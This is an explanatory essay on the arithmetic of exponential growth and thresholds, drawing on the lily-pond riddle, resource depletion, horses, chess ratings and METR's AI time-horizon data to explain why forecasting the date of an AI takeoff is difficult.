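# Why exponential growth surprises people late, and why the date of an AI takeoff is hard to forecast

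## Exponential growth, thresholds and the date of a transition

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time, as savings do at compound interest. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome on population and resources, uses a French children's riddle to illustrate the "apparent suddenness" with which such growth reaches a fixed limit. A water lily on a pond doubles in size each day, and if nobody cuts it back, it will cover the whole pond in 30 days and choke everything else living in the water. The owner decides not to worry until the plant covers half the pond. That happens on day 29, which leaves one day to save the pond. Brown (1978) opened *The Twenty-Ninth Day* with a version of the riddle that starts from a single leaf.

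Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have a problem much like the pond owner's. Some measures of what AI systems can do have doubled at fairly regular intervals for years, and much depends on when they will reach the level at which AI can do AI research without people.

The time a growing quantity takes to double is its doubling time, and under exponential growth it stays constant. A rule of thumb in *The Limits to Growth* gets it by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, so money at 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years. The level at which people agree to say that the transition has happened is the threshold; for the lily it is a full pond. With the present level, these two numbers give the date:

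time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

The base-2 logarithm, written log₂, counts doublings. For example, log₂ 8 is 3 because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Suppose the lily covers an eighth of the pond this morning. It must grow eightfold to fill the pond, which takes three doublings. At one doubling per day, the owner has three days.

The date depends more on the doubling time than on the size of the pond. If the doubling time is two days instead of one, the wait doubles, whereas doubling the size of the pond adds only one day. *The Limits to Growth* made the same point about farmland, where each doubling of the land's productivity would delay a shortage by only about 30 years, slightly less than the time world population then took to double.

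On ordinary graph paper, an exponential curve stays near the bottom for most of the graph's width and then shoots up. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as the distance from 500 to 1,000, and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

### Three kinds of surprise

People who say that exponential growth surprised them may mean different things. They may mean that the change looked abrupt. The shape of the curve on an ordinary scale makes it look abrupt even to someone who knows the date in advance. An owner who worked out on day 5 that the pond would fill on day 30 still sees half of it fill on the last day.

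A transition can also surprise people because they forecast too late a date. The forecaster may have extended a straight line (a tendency psychologists have measured and call exponential growth bias), used too long a doubling time, or set the threshold too high. The growth itself need not look abrupt. If parents expect a child to grow one inch a year and the child steadily grows two, the child will outgrow the bed earlier than they planned.

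Exponential growth can also surprise people by leaving too little time to act, which depends on how long the response takes as much as on the curve. If a crew needs ten days' notice to clear the lily, the owner has to call by day 20, when the plant covers about a thousandth of the pond. An owner who knows the right date and understands the curve can still miss that deadline.

In the riddle, the owner correctly predicts from the start that the pond will fill in 30 days. Their only mistake is the rule they use to decide when to start worrying.

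*The Limits to Growth* also offers a case where one kind of surprise comes without another. Its authors projected that the world could pass from a large excess of farmland to a serious shortage within about 30 years, and warned that humanity "may have very little time to react". Yet they also denied that the crisis point would catch society unawares, since food prices would climb and diets worsen well before it. So they expected visible symptoms and a short time to respond. (The projection assumed that population growth and the land needed per person would stay as they were around 1970. They did not, and the shortage did not come on that schedule.)

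### Timelines, takeoff and the time horizon

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly useful to far beyond human ability, or the speed of that change. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimated that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic, and many people revised their forecasts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the estimate as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, which concerns timelines, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until AI far surpassed people, which concerns takeoff. Someone could consistently expect AI research to be automated soon and takeoff to be slow.

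METR is better known for a chart of what it calls the time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they then fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task, measured by how long a human needs to complete it. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has an estimated 50% chance of success. One task was to write a short program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files. It took people 56 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, so its estimated chance of success on a 56-minute task is slightly less than 50%.

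The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading them as the time an AI can work alone. Agents, meaning AI models that carry out tasks step by step with tools, typically finish several times faster than a person when they succeed. The 50% is an average success rate across tasks of a given length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and was inconsistent on the rest.

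METR's horizons also show how much the choice of scale matters. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of five models, and the table shows where each falls on a linear chart from zero to 12 hours and on a logarithmic chart from 30 seconds to 12 hours.

| Model | Time horizon | Height on the ordinary chart | Height on the logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
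| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | 0.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 0.6% | 29% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes | 6% | 60% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours | 25% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 100% | 100% |

At the end of 2024, a reader of the linear chart would have seen three points close to zero. The logarithmic chart shows a climb of ten and a half doublings with no sudden jump. The highest figure is very uncertain, though. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available, which left little evidence to set an upper limit.

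Equal steps on the logarithmic chart are equal multiples of human time, but they may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that equal multiples of time mean equal increases in difficulty. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress that looks steady on METR's chart can be uneven when measured by difficulty.

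### Which threshold counts as takeoff

AI forecasters do not agree on which event the date of a takeoff refers to, whereas everyone can agree when a lily has reached the edge of its pond. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several things people mean when they give a date: the arrival of a system with particular abilities, some effect in the physical world, the moment AI takes over AI research with humans effectively out of the loop, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, or a visible takeover by AI. Some of these events could happen years apart. Mowshowitz also points out that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that then help more, has no single starting moment.

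The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to define the milestones by what a company would choose. An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. These definitions are usable, but neither is a level on METR's chart. Dating an Automated Coder from the trend requires a corresponding time horizon, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to it, in which case the formula has no threshold to use. They have since turned to other measures, chiefly uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work.

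Even when a threshold can be placed on the METR chart, its date depends on the task length and reliability required. In an early 2026 explainer for policymakers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip used the chart to project 2028 for tasks that take a person a week, 2029 for a month and 2031 for a year. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were roughly five times shorter when they required 80% success. That delays the date for any given task length by 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months at the seven-month doubling time they first estimated.

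The kind of work can matter more than either. METR (2026) estimated that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a program's windows, are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. That is a lag of five to seven doublings, or three to four years if both horizons double every seven months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

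AI agents' abilities look just as uneven within AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but 25% of writing code to serve finished models to users. By METR's definition, a 50% horizon on these tasks would be somewhere near two to four hours, well short of the 12 hours METR estimated for a model from February.

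In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam concludes from data of this sort that forecasts based on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) badly overstate what AI does in real work, and that the gap is widening. The widening is the more serious problem, because a constant gap, however large, would only delay the date by a fixed number of doublings. If the gap is widening, AI's performance in real work takes longer to double than its benchmark performance, so the delay grows with each doubling still needed.

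METR has begun to test this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published that November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued on tasks whose answers a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful. Even there, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Judgment therefore seems to be improving too, though it started lower and nobody has yet measured the rate well.

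### The thesis and its rival

The claim to be tested is that exponential growth makes the remaining time look long until it has run out. On day 24, the lily covers less than 2 percent of the pond, and very little about the view suggests that the pond will be full in six days. In an explainer, Foxphilip applies the same idea to AI, arguing that, like all exponentials, it may arrive sooner than intuition suggests.

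There is a good reply, which is that a steady exponential is among the easiest things in the world to extrapolate. Plot it on a logarithmic scale and lay a ruler along the line. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, saw the density of components on a chip doubling about once a year and predicted that it would go on doubling, and the trend lasted more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (It did not keep its first pace. Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years in 1975.)

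METR's data have some of the same regularity. David Rein, one of the researchers behind the chart, called the trend "extremely robust" in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, but left open whether it would last. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human timings behind the chart in several ways. The changes shifted the horizons by up to a factor of 2.3 but the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move a forecast date by about 1.2 doubling times, a tolerable error for most purposes.

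The thesis could be true of people who judge by how things look, and the reply of people who calculate. But calculating the date works only if the doubling time holds and somebody knows the threshold, and neither is certain in AI. METR points out in its note on limits that the parameter for how sharply growth in the time horizon speeds up in the AI Futures Project's model can, by itself, move the forecast for the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The people who built that model have also had to move their own dates. In August 2026, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that every forecaster in the group thought one was likely to arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

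## Why most of the change comes in the last few doublings

Each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it, so the last doubling before a threshold supplies half of the final amount, the last three supply seven-eighths, and the last seven supply more than 99%. According to *Albert Bartlett and Implications of Exponential Growth*, the physicist Albert Bartlett, who spent the latter half of his life lecturing on exponential growth, often made the point that people who use a resource at an exponentially growing rate will use about as much of it, or more, in one doubling time as in all of history before.

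### The warning window

Suppose people first notice a process when it has reached a fraction f of the threshold. The formula for the time to a threshold then gives the time they have left, the warning window:

warning window = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ f)

A process at 1% of the threshold has to grow a hundredfold to reach it, which takes 6.6 doublings. How long that takes depends on the doubling time.

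| Level at which people notice | Doublings left | Window if it doubles daily | Window if it doubles every four months | Window if it doubles every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 days | 2.2 years | 66 years |
| 3% | 5.1 | 5.1 days | 1.7 years | 51 years |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.3 days | 1.1 years | 33 years |
| 50% | 1 | 1 day | 4 months | 10 years |

These are roughly the doubling times of the lily, METR's time horizons between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and money growing at 7 percent a year. So "3% of the way there" can mean that about five days or about fifty years remain, and readers can't estimate which from the percentage unless they also know the doubling time.

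The time left does not depend on when the process started. If people notice at 3% and the quantity doubles every ten years, they have 51 years before it reaches 100%, whether it has been growing for a century or a millennium. A long period with little visible change is therefore no reason to expect the rest to be slow.

### Why an exponential has no knee

People often describe exponential growth as a flat stretch, then a bend, then a steep climb. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil called the bend the "knee of the curve", marked it on a chart, and wrote that technology was beginning to reach it. A blogger replied in a blog post titled *Singularity is near* (2005) that exponential curves do not have knees.

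The blogger was right, because moving ten doublings along an exponential curve multiplies every height by 1,024. The section from the tenth doubling to the twentieth is therefore 1,024 times as tall at every point as the section from the start to the tenth, and the two look identical once the vertical axis is rescaled by that factor.

On a linear chart that ends today, an exponential curve is at half its full height one doubling before the end, a quarter two doublings before, and below 2% six doublings before. The curve therefore appears to bend somewhere in those last six doublings, wherever the chart ends. *Why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth* demonstrates this with one series that grows by the same factor throughout. The series seems to take off after 1915 when plotted from 1900 to 1920, but when plotted from 1920 to 1940 it looks flat until 1930 and seems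 to take off after 1935. The post also quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson, who had already pointed out that if you plot the curve again five years later, the knee will have moved forward five years.

A drawn exponential does bend most sharply at one point, where its slope on the page is about 0.7. But that point depends on the units. If someone relabels the vertical axis from grains of rice to thousands of grains and keeps the same spacing, the sharpest bend moves ten doublings later, though the rice has not changed. (The blogger went slightly too far in calling exponentials "scale-free". As a commenter, Keith Duggar, pointed out, they do have a built-in time scale, which the doubling time expresses. What they lack is a special date.)

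Kurzweil's definition of the knee is more defensible than the chart. He defined it as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, so it depends on the observer. His example in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) is the internet. In the 1980s it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the general public missed it. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same time, and the effect was obvious. Both are two doublings in two years, but the second pair was large enough to affect ordinary life.

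On this reading, the knee is the level f at which people notice the trend, so its date depends on who is looking. Network engineers presumably noticed the internet in the 1980s. If the trend becomes explosive "shortly after" the knee, as Kurzweil says, then people must notice only when few doublings remain. That may often be true, but it does not follow from the shape of the curve.

Kurzweil also argued that doubling times in computing were getting shorter. When that happens, the growth rate is higher in later periods than in earlier ones, and the line on a logarithmic chart curves upward. A linear chart isn't enough to identify this pattern, because exponential growth with a constant doubling time also curves upward there.

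In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Theodore Modis reads the knee in nearly the opposite way, as a sign that growth is about to slow. He places it at the point where growth with a ceiling starts to fall below the exponential it had followed, and estimates that only about a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings, would then remain.

### The second half of the chessboard

In a story Kurzweil liked to tell, the inventor of chess asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The amounts stay manageable through the first half of the board, growing from spoonfuls to bowls to barrels. After 32 squares the inventor has about 4 billion grains, roughly the crop of one large field. By the 64th square, the emperor would need rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth, oceans included.

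Every square on the board holds one grain more than all the squares before it combined. The fifth holds 16 grains and the first four hold 15, and the 33rd holds one more than the first 32, so the second half of the board isn't special in this respect. When the emperor runs out of grain depends on the size of his harvest. If he owns a thousand such fields, he runs out on square 42, and if he owns a million, on square 52. The halfway line matters only because an emperor is likely to run out somewhere beyond it.

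In 2001 Kurzweil placed computing just past the middle of the chessboard, because its performance had doubled slightly more than 32 times since the first programmable computers of the Second World War. That position depends on when the count starts. By Kurzweil's figures, the speed that a given sum could buy had been doubling every three years since 1910, so counting from that date would put computing about a dozen squares further on. Computing also has no equivalent of the 64th square, so it has no definite halfway point.

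According to gentic.news' *Anthropic CEO Warns* (2026), which relied on a post on X, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2026 that AI was on "square 40 out of 64" of the chessboard. Taken literally, this leaves 24 doublings, a factor of about 17 million. Multiplying the 12-hour time horizon METR estimated in February 2026 by 17 million gives a task that would take one person about 100,000 years of full-time work, a higher threshold than any forecaster needs.

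Amodei probably did not mean the chessboard comparison literally. In the February interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had been most surprised by how few people recognised how close that end was. Someone near the end of an exponential does not have 24 doublings to go, at least not of the same quantity. The chessboard conveys a general sense that later steps will be bigger than earlier ones, which would be equally true on square 10.

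Amodei was also surprised, even though he knew the shape of the curve. At Davos in January, he warned that an exponential seems slow and then "just zooms past you" (Fortune, 2026). In September, according to WLTV's *Amodei*, he counted off the doublings again for CBS News, from one to 32, and admitted that he had not fully understood what such rapid progress would mean.

### Bacteria in a bottle

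Albert Bartlett's *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978) uses an example that does have a fixed end. A bottle holds one bacterium at 11:00. The bacteria divide every minute, and the bottle is full at noon. Bartlett asks when an average bacterium would realise that space was running out.

Bartlett said the question had no unique answer, and asked instead whether anyone would see a problem at 11:55, when the bottle is 3% full. The bacteria have taken 55 minutes to fill 1/32 of the bottle, and at that average pace they would need another 28 hours to fill the rest. At the pace of the most recent minute they would need 62 minutes, but because they double every minute, they need only five.

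Suppose the bacteria start looking for more space at 11:58 and find three empty bottles at 11:59. The first bottle is full at noon, two are full at 12:01 and all four at 12:02. Four times the space is two doublings, so the new bottles give them two more minutes. Another two minutes would take twelve more bottles, and an extra hour would take more than a billion billion.

Detecting the growth earlier also gains little time. A bacterium that can detect crowding at 0.1% instead of 1% is ten times more sensitive but gains only 3.3 minutes. Raising the threshold tenfold would gain the same amount of time, because the formula depends only on the ratio between the detection level and the threshold.

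Bartlett applied the example to his own town. A letter writer had argued in a Boulder newspaper that population growth was no problem because the valley had 15 times as much open land as developed land. The valley was therefore one-sixteenth full, which Bartlett translated as four minutes to noon. This is correct but somewhat unfair, because four doublings take these bacteria four minutes and take a town growing at 2 percent a year about 140 years. The open land didn't prove that there was no problem, but the letter writer was not necessarily wrong to feel unhurried.

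### How long the chromium would last

A mine differs slightly from a bottle, because what grows is the amount people take out each year, and what runs down is the stock. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, by Donella Meadows and colleagues, gave a formula for this case. Let s be the number of years the known reserves would last if use stayed constant, and r the annual growth rate of use. If people use one unit in the first year and the rate grows continuously, they will have used (eʳᵀ − 1) ÷ r units after T years. The reserves amount to s units. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives

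T = ln(rs + 1) ÷ r

where ln is the natural logarithm. The book's main example is chromium, which it chose because the reserves looked so ample. The world had 775 million metric tons and mined 1.85 million a year, so s was about 420 years. Use was growing at 2.6 percent a year. Then rs + 1 is 11.92, its natural logarithm is 2.48, and dividing by 0.026 gives 95 years. With five times the reserves, the same steps give 154 years. Quintupling the ore buys 59 years, a little over two doubling times.

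| Resource | Years at constant use | Yearly growth in use | Years at growing use | Years with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 2,300 | 4.1% | 111 | 150 |
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6% | 95 | 154 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 | 48 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 3.9% | 20 | 50 |
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9 | 29 |

The formula reproduces these figures and nearly all the others in the book, though mercury and cobalt are off by two and five years. Coal had more than five times as many years of supply as chromium at constant use, but only 16 more years once growth was included, because its use was growing faster. Gold's supply barely changed, because eleven years is less than one doubling time at 4.1 percent, and exponential growth over so short a period is close to a straight line.

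Even if people had recycled all chromium from 1970 onward, a single year's demand would, by the book's calculation, have exceeded the entire stock after 235 years.

### What the economists objected to

Converted to dates, the table's figures imply that gold would have run out in 1979, petroleum in 1990 and copper in 1991. With five times the reserves, they would have run out in 1999, 2020 and 2018 respectively. All six dates have passed, and people were still producing all three resources in 2026.

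Economists had objected early on that the calculation holds fixed the things that scarcity changes. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so buyers use less of it or switch to something else, and mining companies find it worth digging poorer ore. Critics also argued, according to Wikipedia's article on *The Limits to Growth*, that what counts as a resource changes over time. Europeans worried about running out of ship timber from the 1500s on, until shipbuilders switched to iron and then steel. In 1980, the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals, including chromium, would be cheaper ten years later after adjusting for inflation, and all five were.

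Slowing the growth in use extends a resource's life far more than finding new reserves does. New reserves raise s, which is inside the formula's logarithm, so even large discoveries add only a modest amount of time. Halving the growth rate of chromium use to 1.3 percent stretches its 95 years to about 144, nearly as long as it would last with five times the ore. Growth in oil use did slow, and world use roughly doubled in the 50 years after 1970, whereas growth at 3.9 percent would have multiplied it by seven.

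Reserves can also keep growing. "Known reserves" are what companies have found and can profitably extract, and companies have little reason to look for ore they won't need for decades. If discoveries keep pace with use, known oil reserves can stay at 31 years' worth of use for a very long time. In terms of the warning window, the threshold rises as fast as the quantity, so f stays constant and the quantity never reaches the threshold.

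Meadows and colleagues knew much of this. They wrote that actual availability would depend on ore grades, costs, technology and substitution, and ran a computer model that included these factors. In that run, chromium use rose, peaked and declined as the price climbed, and mining had practically stopped after 125 years, with 5 percent of the ore left. Doubling the reserves in 1970 extended mining to only 145 years. Their broader, weaker claim was that most important nonrenewable resources would be extremely costly within a hundred years, whatever people discovered or invented, "as long as the demand for resources continues to grow exponentially". The claim depends mostly on that condition, and the economists argued that high prices would end the exponential growth in demand.

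The book still has defenders. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compared the book's scenarios with thirty years of data and found that industrial output, food production and pollution had moved much as in one of them. Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, called it "still prescient" after 50 years. Both defended the book's world model, in which population, industry, food, resources and pollution affect one another. Neither result supports the simple table of reserves. A good fit during the years of growth is also limited evidence about where the limit lies, because growth well below a limit looks much the same whether the limit is low or high.

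None of this changes the arithmetic. If the threshold is fixed and the doubling time is constant, half the growth comes in the last doubling, and three extra bottles allow exactly two more doublings. Whether those conditions hold depends on the facts about bacteria, chromium or AI, and cannot be worked out from the formula.

As with the pond, an error in the threshold matters less than one in the doubling time. If one person thinks the decisive AI time horizon is a month of work and another thinks it is a year, their thresholds differ by a factor of twelve. But if the horizon doubles every four months, their predicted dates are only 14 months apart.

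## Why steady improvement can end in sudden overtaking

Improvement can cause a sudden change even when it is linear rather than exponential. Suppose ploughing a field costs $10 with a horse and $20 with an engine, and the engine gets 50 cents cheaper every year. For twenty years no farmer has a reason to switch. After that the engine is cheaper, and every farmer whose horse dies replaces it with an engine.

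### Horses, chess and questions at Anthropic

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, made this argument in *Horses*, a short essay of December 2025. By Jones's account, engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years, which made no difference to horses for the first 120. Then 90% of America's horses disappeared within two decades. (At 20% a decade engines double in quality every 38 years, so this growth was exponential, but very slow.)

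The history is messier than that. If engines date from about 1700, the first 120 years end around 1820, but the number of American horses kept rising for nearly another century, partly because rail freight had to be carted to and from stations. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, 19 million in 1930, just under 8 million in 1950 and 3 million in 1960. The number therefore fell by about 60% in the two decades after 1930, but took four decades from 1920 to fall by nearly 90%. The smooth curve also combines two technologies, since steam engines account for much of the improvement and petrol tractors for much of the replacement of horses. Four decades is still short compared with two centuries, so I think most of the argument holds.

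Computer chess, Jones wrote, improved by about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. Elo is the rating system chess players use. If a computer's rating exceeds a grandmaster's by d points, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A computer that starts 1,000 points behind and gains 50 a year does this:

| Year | Rating gap | Computer's expected score |
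|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 | −500 | 5% |
| 15 | −250 | 19% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 25 | +250 | 81% |
| 30 | +500 | 95% |

The rating rises in a straight line, but the results barely move for the first ten years. A computer 1,000 points behind and one 2,000 points behind both lose almost every game, so an observer can tell them apart by their ratings but not by their results.

In Jones's example, the grandmaster goes from winning 90% of games to losing 90% in ten years, but at the stated rate of 50 points a year this would take about 15 years. The computer's expected score is 10% when it is rated 382 points below the grandmaster and 90% when it is rated 382 points above, so it would have to gain about 763 points. In ten years it would gain 500, which would raise its expected score only from 19% to 81%.

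The essay also dates the grandmaster's comfortable lead to 2000, which is too late, at least for the strongest machines. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Vladimir Kramnik could only draw a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002. But the pace looks about right. Deep Blue scored 2 out of 6 against Kasparov in 1996, and the machine Hydra scored 5½ out of 6 against Michael Adams, another top grandmaster, in 2005. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of roughly 540 points in nine years, or 60 a year, although two six-game matches against different opponents give only a rough estimate of the rate.

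Jones's last example is from Anthropic, where in 2024 he and other early employees were answering about 4,000 technical questions a month from new hires. At the end of that year the company's AI model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later people were getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. Many of those were probably questions nobody would have asked a colleague, so comparing the 30,000 with the original 4,000 somewhat overstates Claude's lead. The 80% drop in questions to people is stronger evidence. Unlike the farmers, who had to wait for a horse to die, new hires could switch as soon as Claude's answers were good enough. They had every reason to, because asking Claude takes seconds and interrupts nobody.

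### Small errors over many steps

A task with many steps can go from nearly impossible to nearly routine when an AI becomes slightly more reliable at each step. If the AI gets each step right with probability p, mistakes are independent, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing all n steps is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 |
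| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising an AI's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement to anyone testing single steps, but it raises the chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. The number of steps an AI can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its failure rate per step, which gives 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. If engineers halve the failure rate at regular intervals, the length of task the AI can manage doubles at the same intervals. This is one possible explanation for the exponential growth in METR's time horizons.

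A constant failure rate is probably too simple an explanation. It would make the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, but Kwa and colleagues found about a fifth. Repeated attempts at the same task do not behave like independent coin tosses either. Nguyen and Fithian, who recomputed METR's horizons, calculated that if success depended only on the AI and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures. In METR's data, 83% were. So some tasks are beyond a given AI, and others easy for it, for reasons other than length.

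A fall in average success on longer tasks could therefore mean that agents make mistakes at a steady rate as they work, or that longer tasks more often contain something the agent cannot do. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyses METR's individual runs, argues that the failure rate within a task can be identified from repeated runs but not from time-horizon curves. The pⁿ model also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. An agent that notices its errors and goes back to fix them only needs to get each step right eventually.

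### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 and 2023, AI researchers argued about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected dozens of tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored no better than chance and models above a certain size did much better. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

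Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a test gives credit only when every digit of a five-digit answer is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores 59%. The score is again pⁿ, here with n = 5. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. They also deliberately made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

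Neither side won outright. Du and colleagues (2024) later found that on some tasks, even with smooth scoring, models did no better than chance until their error at predicting text fell below a certain level. Harsh scoring is also sometimes right, since a bank has little use for a sum with four digits out of five correct. Still, the reply shows that a jump in test scores is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

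More recent evidence on ordinary work points towards gradual improvement. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI ability jumps abruptly on narrow sets of tasks or rises broadly and continuously. Experienced workers evaluated AI output more than 60,000 times, on over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what jobs involve. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, with little evidence of abrupt jumps. However, an employer who will accept a 65% success rate goes from not using AI to using it fully partway through that gradual rise.

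### The last part of the job

Jones still had a job after Claude took over answering questions, because that was only part of his work. A farm horse only pulled things, so a cheaper way to pull left it with no work.

Suppose AI takes over a fraction *a* of the hours in a job and does that work in almost no time, while a person still has to do the rest. Output per person becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times what it was. If the fraction rises by ten percentage points a year, most of the gain in output comes at the end. Output has only doubled after five years, but it is five times the original after eight years and ten times after nine. After ten years no human hours are left, and people's time no longer limits output.

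*Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026) is the mathematics blogger dynomight's first-hand account of the early part of this curve. AI could often do in minutes what would have taken dynomight hours, but the overall gain was only about 50%, because mathematics also involves thinking of theorems, writing up and reorganising. By the formula, automating a third of the hours would give a 50% gain. Dynomight compares this to air travel, where a plane ten times as fast would not shorten a trip from London to Rome much, because you would still have to get to the airport and wait to board.

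The automated share of a job may not rise at an even pace. The last tenth may be last because it is the hardest to automate, in which case output could stay at five or ten times the old level for years. People also rearrange their work around a new tool, which can shrink the remaining part or remove it. dynomight argues that as long as doing mathematics includes people understanding it, the human brain limits the speed, however good the AI becomes. That limit applies only if people insist on understanding the mathematics.

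### Straight on one scale, exponential on another

Progress that is steady on one scale can be exponential on another. The chess computer's rating rises linearly, by 50 Elo points a year. But every 400 points multiply its odds of winning by ten, so its odds grow exponentially, doubling every 2.4 years.

The shape of AI progress also depends on how it is measured. Progress looks close to a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks, but it is exponential on METR's time horizon. Gregory Lewis argued in an August 2026 essay that these are essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical scales, and that neither scale measures capability. Each additional six percentage points of METR's tasks that a model solves corresponds to about one doubling of its time horizon, so steady gains in the test score produce exponential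 growth in the time horizon.

Lewis suspects the exponential reflects more about people than about AI. The time a person needs for a task rises steeply as the task gets harder for them. An adult recalls an item from the times table faster than a child can work it out, but the same adult might need weeks with textbooks to solve a problem that a doctoral student solves in an exam. We would not normally conclude that the student is thousands of times better at mathematics.

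Lewis's best example compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 293 minutes, with Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than 293, so if minutes measured ability, this one upgrade would outweigh all previous AI progress. That makes it hard to believe that minutes of human time are proportional to anything we would ordinarily call ability. The example does not refute the exponential, because any quantity that more than doubles grows by more than its previous total.

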